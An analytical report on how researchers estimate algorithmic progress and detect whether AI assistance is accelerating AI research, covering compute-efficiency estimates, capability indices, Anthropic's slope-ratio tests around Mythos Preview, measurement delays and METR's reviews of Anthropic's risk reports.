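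Some of the gain on any benchmark may come from training on similar questions, which raises scores more than it improves the model on other tasks. The Epoch AI author thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models do carry over at least some of what they learn to other tasks. For detecting a speed-up, it matters whether developers do more of this training than before. If they always did it to the same extent, the slope would be too steep in both periods, but the ratio of the two slopes would be about right.

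The older estimates have a similar problem. They rely on published scores on text prediction, and over the years researchers may have adopted ways of running the test that make the same model score better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges this but argues that the measured gains are probably too large for it to explain.

### Data and post-training

Better training data is probably the largest factor that older estimates measured badly. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the progress, but also sees signs that new model designs and training procedures have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations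 of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 text saved 12× in compute, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe saved 3.7×.

Multiplying these gives 44×, but the two changes together saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year, far below 3×. Patel and Han mention several reasons: their models were small, the result depends on which recipe represents each year, and different data would do better on coding or problem-solving benchmarks. They also suspect careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from poorer text without much harm.

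Gundlach estimated a similar rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight chips. With the text and model size held constant, contestants' methods improved about 1.6× a year. Adding better data raises this to roughly 2.2×. But Gundlach attributes much of that gain to how developers used the text, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on many passes through the same small collection. Better text, with the amount held fixed, would account for only 2× to 4× over the whole period.

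Data can improve without a bigger budget, and AI could make some of the improvements. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observes that many past data improvements came from trying a change and measuring the result, which automated researchers could do in bulk.

For post-training, Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. The published estimates also use different measures. The one that ends in 2023 is based on how well a model predicts a fixed collection of text, which better training data improves only slightly. Later estimates use benchmarks, so they include some of the gains from data and post-training. The Epoch AI author thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but is unsure what the rate was before post-training became important.

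### Methods that work better at larger scale

The most serious challenge to the estimates is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach and other MIT researchers released in November 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026. They reran old and new methods at small scale and found a combined gain of 7.9×, which explains hardly any of the supposed 22,000-fold improvement.

Among the individual changes tested, a newer activation function (the simple operation between a network's layers) improved efficiency by 1.17×, a better way of encoding word positions improved it by 1.44×, and different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Estimates for untested changes were borrowed: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76×,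 roughly 290 times too small.

Their explanation is that the gain from a method can depend on the size of the training run. They define the gain as a function f(C), where a new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is constant, the method is scale-independent and a small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If f grows with C, the method is scale-dependent and a small experiment will understate the gain in a large run.

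The Transformer appears to be of this kind. The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. To reach one level of error, the Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower error, which took more compute for both, it needed 29× less. In the fitted curves, the error above its floor falls as C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer:

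C_LSTM ∝ C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067) = C_Transformer^1.39

Dividing by the Transformer's compute gives an advantage that grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

The total of 3,360× comes from extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the researchers' figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer accounts for 352× and the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7×. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The share could be even higher if the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in its 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in which it does, reaching 7× in one and 20× in the other.

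### How buying chips can look like better methods

If this is right, faster growth in compute is enough to raise measured algorithmic progress. If nobody invented anything after the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, and developers trained the same design with 4.1× more compute each year, every new model would be larger, so its advantage over an LSTM would be larger too. The MIT researchers calculate that an analyst comparing these models with LSTMs would report efficiency gains of about 63% a year.

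Suppose compute starts to grow twice as fast on the logarithmic scale, or about 17× a year. Because the advantage is a power of compute, its growth rate also doubles, from 1.63× to about 2.7× a year. The analyst would conclude that the pace of algorithmic progress had doubled, although no one had discovered anything. If the company had also begun to use AI in its research that year, AI would look like the cause. Using the same method every year would not prevent this error, because the error grows whenever compute growth speeds up.

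The estimate also depends on the reference model. The same series of models has a constant 2× advantage over ordinary Transformers, so its rate of progress measured against them is zero. A measure of what a developer's researchers, human or AI, have added recently should use last year's methods at this year's scale as the reference. An older reference also counts the growing gains from much earlier inventions.

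Another way to remove the effect is to hold compute fixed. An earlier version of the MIT analysis gave a gain of 21,400× when compute rose as it did historically, against 155× at a constant 10^18 operations. Forethought converts these to halving times of about 7 and 13 months, counting from 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads the 155× over 2012 to 2023, which gives a halving time of about 18 months. Much of the gain at fixed compute comes from one event, the switch to the Transformer.

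### The replies

The extrapolation is the weakest point, because experiments that took three days on eight chips and used at most about 10^18 operations stand in for training runs thousands of times larger. If the measured gap between the two exponents is wrong by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. Varying the exponent another way gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The total also changed between versions, and was 6,930× in the conference abstract. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if anyone spent years tuning them, as researchers did with Transformers. The estimate of the share that depends on scale is more robust, since the two large changes still made up the majority in all these tests.

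The Epoch AI post, written by the first author of the criticized study, largely accepts that scale matters. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to believe from the differences in design alone. But the post objects to drawing such strong conclusions from such small experiments. It also notes that models improved a great deal over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

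Byrnes goes further, arguing that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of the estimation method. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The Epoch AI researchers would then count an extra tenfold improvement over seven years, or 1.4× a year, even if algorithms had not changed. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer itself and the correction to Chinchilla scaling, have added less than 10× since 2018.

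Several commenters on the post thought this was too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the MIT team had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that these techniques were important but came after mid-2023, where the MIT study stops. The study therefore challenges the 22,000× figure but is much weaker evidence about progress since mid-2023, which is when AI could have helped.

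Another commenter doubted that the Epoch AI researchers would have made the mistake. The commenter argued that their data include many models of different sizes from different years, so if later models with the same compute were no better, the equation should find no progress. Byrnes answered that everyone agrees later models are better at equal compute, and that the disagreement is about how much better.

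The commenter's point holds in principle, but the large models in this data are mostly recent, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale. In the conference paper, the researchers tried versions of the equation in which the scaling exponents changed over the years, which is roughly what scale-dependent methods would produce. These versions predicted left-out models about as well as the one with fixed exponents and steady progress, so the data on 231 models could not distinguish between the two accounts.

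Larger controlled experiments might reduce the uncertainty in these estimates. Patel and Han's runs were about ten times the size of the largest in the MIT study, but they used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4.

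## Telling a change of pace from ordinary variation

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with compute estimates by measuring what models can do instead. Effective compute depends on training compute, which companies keep secret, and on a guess about how much compute older methods would have needed. A capability index needs only benchmark results, and each new model adds a data point once someone tests it. Anthropic has looked for acceleration in such an index since April 2026.

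The index is still linked to effective compute. In the equation C = k ln F + b, better methods raise b, and effective compute expresses that gain as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. The score is therefore k times the logarithm of effective compute, plus a constant. If k stays the same and effective compute grows by a steady multiple, the score rises in a straight line, and if that growth rate doubles, the line becomes twice as steep. But the link is loose, because a model that reasons for longer before it answers scores higher by using more compute when it runs. The index's slope can therefore change for reasons unrelated to how efficiently a developer trains its models.

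### One score from scattered benchmarks

Averaging a model's benchmark results doesn't work, because most models have taken only some of the tests and 60% means something different on each. Exam designers have the same problem when candidates sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues applied the idea to whole benchmarks, with the equation

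score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose there are three benchmarks, all with α = 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the middle one, while model B scores 73% on the middle one and 27% on the hard one. If the middle benchmark has difficulty 0, A must be at −1 and B at 1, because σ(−1) is 0.27 and σ(1) is 0.73. The easy benchmark must then be at −2 and the hard one at 2. If model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it must be at 2. C is three units above A, although they have no benchmark in common.

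Real results never fit this neatly, so a program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction, so the units are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by assigning set values to one benchmark. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

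The record score rose in a nearly straight line even though the fit doesn't use release dates, and the 95% interval for its yearly gain is fairly narrow, at 0.45 to 0.67 in the paper's units. This regularity makes it reasonable to look for a bend. But the straightness of the trend depends on the assumed shape of σ, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others and could bend the line. It is reassuring that the scores closely track the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85), even though METR measures something quite different.

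A single number also doesn't show what each company is good at. Claude models score higher than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with more coding tests would rank them higher.

### Dividing two slopes

The slope ratio is a simple test for a bend. The researcher plots the record-setting models by date and picks one as the breakpoint. They then fit one straight line to the models up to it and another to the models from it onwards, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means the pace has doubled.

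In this invented example, a company releases a model every four months. The first six each gain 4 points, and the seventh gains 8.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Score | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 | 128 |

The early slope is 12 points a year whichever breakpoint the researcher picks, but the late slope depends on how many ordinary models share the second line with model 7. (The breakpoint model counts in both lines.)

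| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 12 | 15.6 | 1.3 |
| Model 5 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Model 6 | 12 | 24 | 2.0 |

The same seven scores therefore show a pace that has risen by a third or one that has doubled, depending on the breakpoint. The later the breakpoint, the more the ratio depends on the last model. If model 7's true score were up to 2 points higher or lower, the ratio would be between 1.15 and 1.45 with the breakpoint at model 4, but between 1.5 and 2.5 at model 6. The ratio also depends on release dates. If the company had released model 7 two months later with the same score, the ratio at model 6 would be 1.3 instead of 2.0.

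### The test of April 2026

Anthropic first used the slope ratio in April 2026, in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It had previously relied mainly on a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them could hardly be speeding up AI research by much. Mythos Preview passed the thresholds for strong human performance on nearly all of them, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses the overall pace of progress as a new way to rule out such a speedup. If progress has not sped up at all, AI is probably not speeding it up, unless something else slowed progress at the same time. For example, AI help could be making up for ideas that have become harder to find.

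Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and internal benchmarks, so the two halves of the data are only loosely connected, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. For the trend, Anthropic took each of its models at its best setting and kept only those that set a new company record. It then calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

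The ratio of the pace after the breakpoint to the pace before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from how strongly the last model affects the later slope, as in the invented example.

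Mythos Preview's score was also unusually hard to measure, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in the result imply large differences in capability. At α = 1, going from 50% to 51% takes a gain of 0.04 units, and going from 97% to 98% takes 0.42. A few mislabelled answers can therefore change a strong model's score a lot. Anthropic calls the error bars "quite large". It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. The error bars measure how much a score depends on which of its benchmarks Anthropic includes, but not how the score would change with kinds of test that Anthropic doesn't use.

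Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It kept the mix its teams already track, to avoid choosing tests that would raise or lower the new model's score, but acknowledges that this mix is also a selection. The teams presumably track what the company is trying to improve. If so, the AECI probably overstates progress in general ability, and the ratio would also be too high if the company had recently begun to train harder for those tasks.

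Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models in turn to see whether the ratio stayed roughly stable, and repeated the calculation for each past release date using only the data available then. This second check, a walk-forward test, matters because a new model always has few results, and its first score could be biased in the same direction each time. If every release had looked like a break on its own release date, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic published no figures from either check, so readers don't know how often an ordinary release would have produced a ratio of 1.86.

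The jump itself is probably real. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier record-setting models, which rose 13.6 points a year. The new model was therefore about five months ahead of the old trend. In the fit that Anthropic published in June, the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval was only 2.7 points below its score. Uncertainty of that size could shrink the jump to about 3 points but would not remove it. The slope is far less certain, because a single model can show that a company is ahead of its trend but not how fast it is now moving. Anthropic itself said in April that it did not know whether the new slope would last. (It attributes the jump to human research.)

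### Whether the bend lasted

Results from more models can distinguish a step from a bend. After a step, later models fall on a line parallel to the old one but above it, while after a bend they rise steadily further above the old line. In the invented example, if model 8 gains the usual 4 points, as expected after a step, the ratios at the three latest breakpoints become 1.4, 1.5 and 0.9, so the one at the latest breakpoint falls back towards 1. If it gains 8 points again, as expected after a lasting bend, the ratios are 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8, which are similar to each other.

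Anthropic published these AECI scores over the following months:

| Date of the fit | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 156.19–162.84 | not given |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32–165.39 | 67 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |
| August 2026 | Model 2 (unreleased) | 162.79 | not given | not given |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 97 |
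| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 64 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 46 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, released between the two, were on the old line. Anthropic argued in June that if AI help were compounding from one model to the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line than Mythos Preview. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old line. Anthropic did not think this showed a further change of slope but called the evidence "not conclusive". By September it was more confident, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that moved the whole line up.

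Scores from different months are not directly comparable, because Anthropic refits the index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between June and September, although the model had not changed. That drop is larger than the 1.25-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the September fit.

It is safer to compare models within one fit and add up the gaps. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in June, and Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in September. That is a gain of 4.9 points in the 147 days from 7 April to 1 September, or about 12 points a year. Over the same period, Anthropic would have gained about 6 points at the old pace, almost 12 at 28.8 points a year, and 27 at 67.4 points a year. The rate of 67.4 can be ruled out. The rate of 28.8 is unlikely, but the intervals are too wide to exclude it.

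Anthropic's best model is not always in the series, though. In August it described Model 2, which it was using internally, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not intend to release it. Model 2's AECI score was 1.5 points above that of Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates this to about a month of progress but suspects that the index understates the model's ability, because Anthropic probably didn't train it in the wide range of skills that a product needs. Model 2 gained much more on a test of Anthropic's own research problems. Any general index has this weakness for this purpose, since a model built to help with AI research could greatly speed up a company's work and score barely higher than the previous model.

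In September, METR similarly noted that Mythos 5.1 was on trend in the AECI, but that the model's result in a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget was consistent with an above-trend gain in some AI research skills. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models for tasks like that one. It also suspected, though it was not sure, that these skills alone would not drastically speed up AI research.

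### Earlier bends

Other models had departed from a trend before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI extended the public ECI back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The ratio is about 1.9, close to the lowest of Anthropic's three ratios, and the faster pace has lasted about two years. The earlier rate is uncertain because few benchmarks cover models from before 2023. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

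AI assistance can't have caused much of this change, because Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in 2024. Popst, commenting on a research forum, argues that AI coding tools could have made researchers faster only from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex onwards, at least 18 months after the bend. Most people in the field would probably choose an earlier date for when the tools began to help, but not as early as April 2024.

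Training methods did change that year. Developers released the first reasoning models and used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models use more compute to answer each question. Popst suspects that the resulting acceleration is temporary, because these methods initially used very little compute. A company can easily give ten times as much compute to a method that uses 1% of its total, but not to one that already uses half.

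Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully than a slope ratio can. It covers four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this. A curve that only fits noise in past data does badly on this test.

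On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. It would have been hard to tell from the first reasoning model alone whether the 2024 break was a jump, a faster trend, or both. The result also held up when the researchers prepared the data in each of four ways. One of these corrected for the fact that, in any trend made of record-setting models, companies seem to progress faster if they merely release models more often.

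WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Its tasks give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for those conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a modest acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in areas where answers are harder to check may not have sped up nearly as much.

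Even with two years of data, the shape of the curve and the date of the bend remain uncertain. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The ECI bends in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, while METR's time horizons bend in October. Identifying the cause of a bend by its timing would require allowing for an error of about six months, which is a long time when a company releases several models a year.

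The 2024 bend also affects how to read Anthropic's ratios. Anthropic's early line starts with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after the bend. The ratios of 1.86 and 4.3 therefore compare Mythos Preview with a pace that had already sped up. Including the slower years before 2024 would have made them larger without any change in Mythos Preview.

### What would tell a lasting bend from an outlier

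Detecting a change of pace mainly takes time. If the old pace is 14 points a year and the new one 28, the two trend lines are 3.5 points apart after three months, 7 after six months and 14 after a year. The intervals for recent models extend 3 or 4 points below the score and up to 7 above it, so a single release would not be enough to tell the two paces apart with any confidence until about eight months had passed. Several releases would help, but less than the same number of independent measurements would, because most are tested on the same benchmarks and share the same errors.

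Developers could use that time better by publishing the old line, the steeper line and the scores each predicts for particular dates before the next models are ready. This would remove the choice of breakpoint, which accounts for more than a factor of two in Anthropic's result. It would also bring the test closer to Epoch AI's, which rates a curve by its predictions. The walk-forward ratios would be useful for the same reason. Anthropic has had fewer than ten record-setting models since Claude 3 Opus, so there would be only a handful of past ratios, but even five between 0.8 and 1.3 would make 1.86 look unusual.

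Harder tests are also needed. As long as most benchmarks are too easy for the newest model, its score will be the least certain point on the chart, and the slope ratio depends on that point more than on any other. Developers would need to write the harder tests before the model arrives and run them on older models too, because a benchmark run only on the newest model can't show how far ahead it is.

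## The delay before AI help shows in the trend

Even with harder tests and a breakpoint chosen in advance, a capability trend would show AI help late. When a model helps a researcher find a better method, the trend changes only after the developer has used that method in a later model and tested it. Outsiders can't see the change until the developer publishes the score. A developer could therefore be getting a great deal of help from its models while its trend still looked ordinary.

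### From a new model to a point on the chart

Mythos Preview has the best-known dates. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Some of the benefit probably came quickly. Coding up a single idea could once take a day or two, so researchers left some experiments undone. One of them told METR that they now try many more with AI help (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

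The idea then has to work, first in a small experiment and later in larger ones, because a method can help small and large models by different amounts. These experiments need chips, and faster coding doesn't make chips run faster. Anthropic also says it becomes surer of the size of a research contribution over time, so even the people who made one may not know at first how large it was.

How soon an idea can be used in training depends on the kind of idea. A change to a model's design or pre-training text usually has to wait for the next large pre-training run, while developers can add a post-training improvement to an existing model. AI help may take effect fastest through data. According to Axios, Anthropic uses its strongest models heavily for generating data as well as for coding. If that data goes into training, a model's output can help train its successor without any researcher having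 a new idea.

Testing the finished model can also be slow. Outside partners who tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks before its release had time for only a limited number of experiments, so Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic published the model's scores on 7 April, 42 days after staff got the early version.

Help from Mythos Preview could show up only in later models. Mythos 5 was the next model to set a record, and Anthropic published its system card on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was no further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took as evidence that AI help was not compounding. This comparison is a fair test of help with data, engineering and post-training, which could have reached Mythos 5 in time. But it is a weak test of help with model design or pre-training, because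 Anthropic may have started pre-training Mythos 5 before Mythos Preview had contributed anything.

### Why a bend reflects earlier models

Anthropic had raised the delay in April, as one of four reasons for thinking that the bend at Mythos Preview did not mean AI had doubled the pace of its research. It wrote, "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." The threshold in its safety framework concerns how much a model speeds up research once people are using it. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the pace of the work that built it, including any help from older models. Even if AI had caused the whole bend, the models responsible would have been Opus 4.6 and its predecessors. Opus 4.6 came out only 19 days before staff got Mythos Preview, so much of any help probably came from even older models.

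This argument is correct, although Mythos Preview might have helped a little with the last stages of its own development, since staff had an early version for six weeks before Anthropic published the final scores. But the argument only rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend. It doesn't show how much the model was speeding up research in April. The slope ends at Mythos Preview, so the chart would have looked the same whether that help was small or very large.

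The argument also weakens Anthropic's main use of the index, which is to rule out AI-driven acceleration when the line stays straight. The measurement is backward-looking whether the line bends or stays straight. A straight line is good evidence that AI help was small some months ago, but it is good evidence about today only if the help grows little during the delay. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme, and help would probably be growing fast at that point.

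A bend in the trend when a new model arrives always reflects help from earlier models, so a developer could make the same argument about each new model. By the time the slope showed that a model had sped up research enough to cross the threshold, staff would already be using a stronger one.

Other evidence can also be delayed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days later.

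Anthropic did not rely on the timing argument alone in April. The most important factor in its decision was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. This evidence is more current than the trend evidence, which Anthropic calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", but it is harder to check, and Anthropic calls reports from its own users "inherently subjective".

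### The cost of a late measurement

A simple illustration gives a sense of how much a delay could matter. Suppose that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so that the gain from AI (the multiplier minus one) is 0.7. Suppose also that this gain doubles every five months and that the measurement is six months old. Today's gain is then

0.7 × 2^(6/5) ≈ 1.6

and today's multiplier is about 2.6. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast the gain grows. The table gives today's multiplier for other delays and growth rates, starting from the same measured 1.7.

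| Age of the measurement | Gain stays constant | Gain doubles every 10 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

With the five-month doubling and the six-month delay, the true multiplier passed 2 about three and a half months ago. The measured multiplier will reach 2 in another two and a half months, so a threshold of 2 on the measured multiplier would not be crossed until the true multiplier was 3.3.

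The delay doesn't matter if the gain from AI help is constant, but that seems unlikely. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude's share of the company's research work grew many times over between February and August 2026. Research output doesn't rise in proportion to that share, so the five-month doubling may still be too fast.

Some of the delay comes from fitting a straight line to the scores. A line through a year of scores gives the average pace over that year. If the pace has been rising steadily, that average is roughly the pace six months before the last model. METR's November estimate uses scores from October 2025 to October 2026, so if the pace is still rising, the estimate is closer to the pace in April 2026 and too low for today. If the pace instead changed once, in late 2025, and then held steady, the estimate matches the current pace. A shorter window would be more up to date but more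 sensitive to the last model's score.

### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders usually build trends from public models and release dates, so they see a change later than a developer's staff do. The gap can be long even when the developer isn't hiding anything. OpenAI presented scores for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025, so the choice of date moves o3's point on the trend by almost four months.

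Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. Staff were using Model 2 heavily and saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, although the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 could therefore help build later models while Mythos 5 was still the latest in the public series.

The public learned about Model 2 from a Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of all its models, released or not. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the interval between these reports at three to six months. The report published on 14 August covers events only up to 15 July, as thezvi notes. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to publication in six weeks, so a developer could start using a new generation of models internally between two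 reports.

The 2026 trend looks different when unreleased models are included. METR obtained their benchmark scores for its November assessment, and Brinsa explains that it dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, thinks the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026)). He argues that this view no longer holds once the unreleased models are added, and that the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

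The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the error bars. The shape of the trend matters more, because the two explanations predict different things for the models that come after the jump. METR also found a lasting change more plausible once it had the newer unreleased models. This weakens the conclusion Anthropic published in September that Mythos Preview was a one-time event, although Anthropic has the best access to its own unreleased models and presumably considered some of them.

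Adding unreleased models can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose a company's models improve by one point a month. Staff get models A, B and C in months 0, 4 and 8, with scores of 100, 104 and 108. The company releases A and B two months after staff get them and never releases C. If an analyst dates A and B by release, in months 2 and 6, but dates C by staff access, in month 8, the last four points seem to have taken two months instead of four, and the pace seems to double. The comparison is fair only if every model on the chart is dated the same way.

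The opposite error is also possible. If a developer starts holding back its best models because they are dangerous, its public trend will flatten even if its research is speeding up. An outsider would then see a slowdown at about the time AI help was growing fastest.

### Earlier indicators

METR had recommended a partial remedy in May 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. The delay also affected the review. METR began work on 6 March, ten days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, and its findings applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

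METR could agree because it had evidence from outside Anthropic. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This kind of evidence is reassuring, but it takes months to accumulate after a release and would never exist for a model like Model 2.

METR therefore recommended that Anthropic also report more leading indicators, meaning measures that change earlier than the capability trend does, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research. A company can measure efficiency in its own experiments as soon as a new method works, without waiting for a large training run that includes the method or for the tests and release that follow. These measurements would still not show how some methods gain or lose value at scale. Spending changes even earlier, but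 it measures the effort put into research, not the results. It would be most useful for checking whether more chips or staff could explain a speed-up.

Asking staff about a model is faster than either, since it can be done in the model's first week. The February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR found several faults in it. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Anthropic followed up with the five people who chose a higher answer, which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk. The survey was also labelled as an input to ruling the threshold in or out, and its main table covered abilities that "we don't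 expect to see".

METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a clear account of how long each person had used the model. METR particularly doubted forecasts of what a model could do with better tools when they came from people who had barely used it. This matters for timing because most respondents to the earliest surveys will have barely used the model.

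METR also objected that in February Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. An indicator that changes only when AI replaces a researcher would be late for the same reason a capability trend is.

By August, Anthropic had leading indicators, but the public could not see them. According to Brinsa, the public Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Early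 indicators probably have this problem in general, because the sooner a measure picks up a new method, the more it is likely to reveal to competitors about which methods work.

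## What it means to attribute a speed-up to AI

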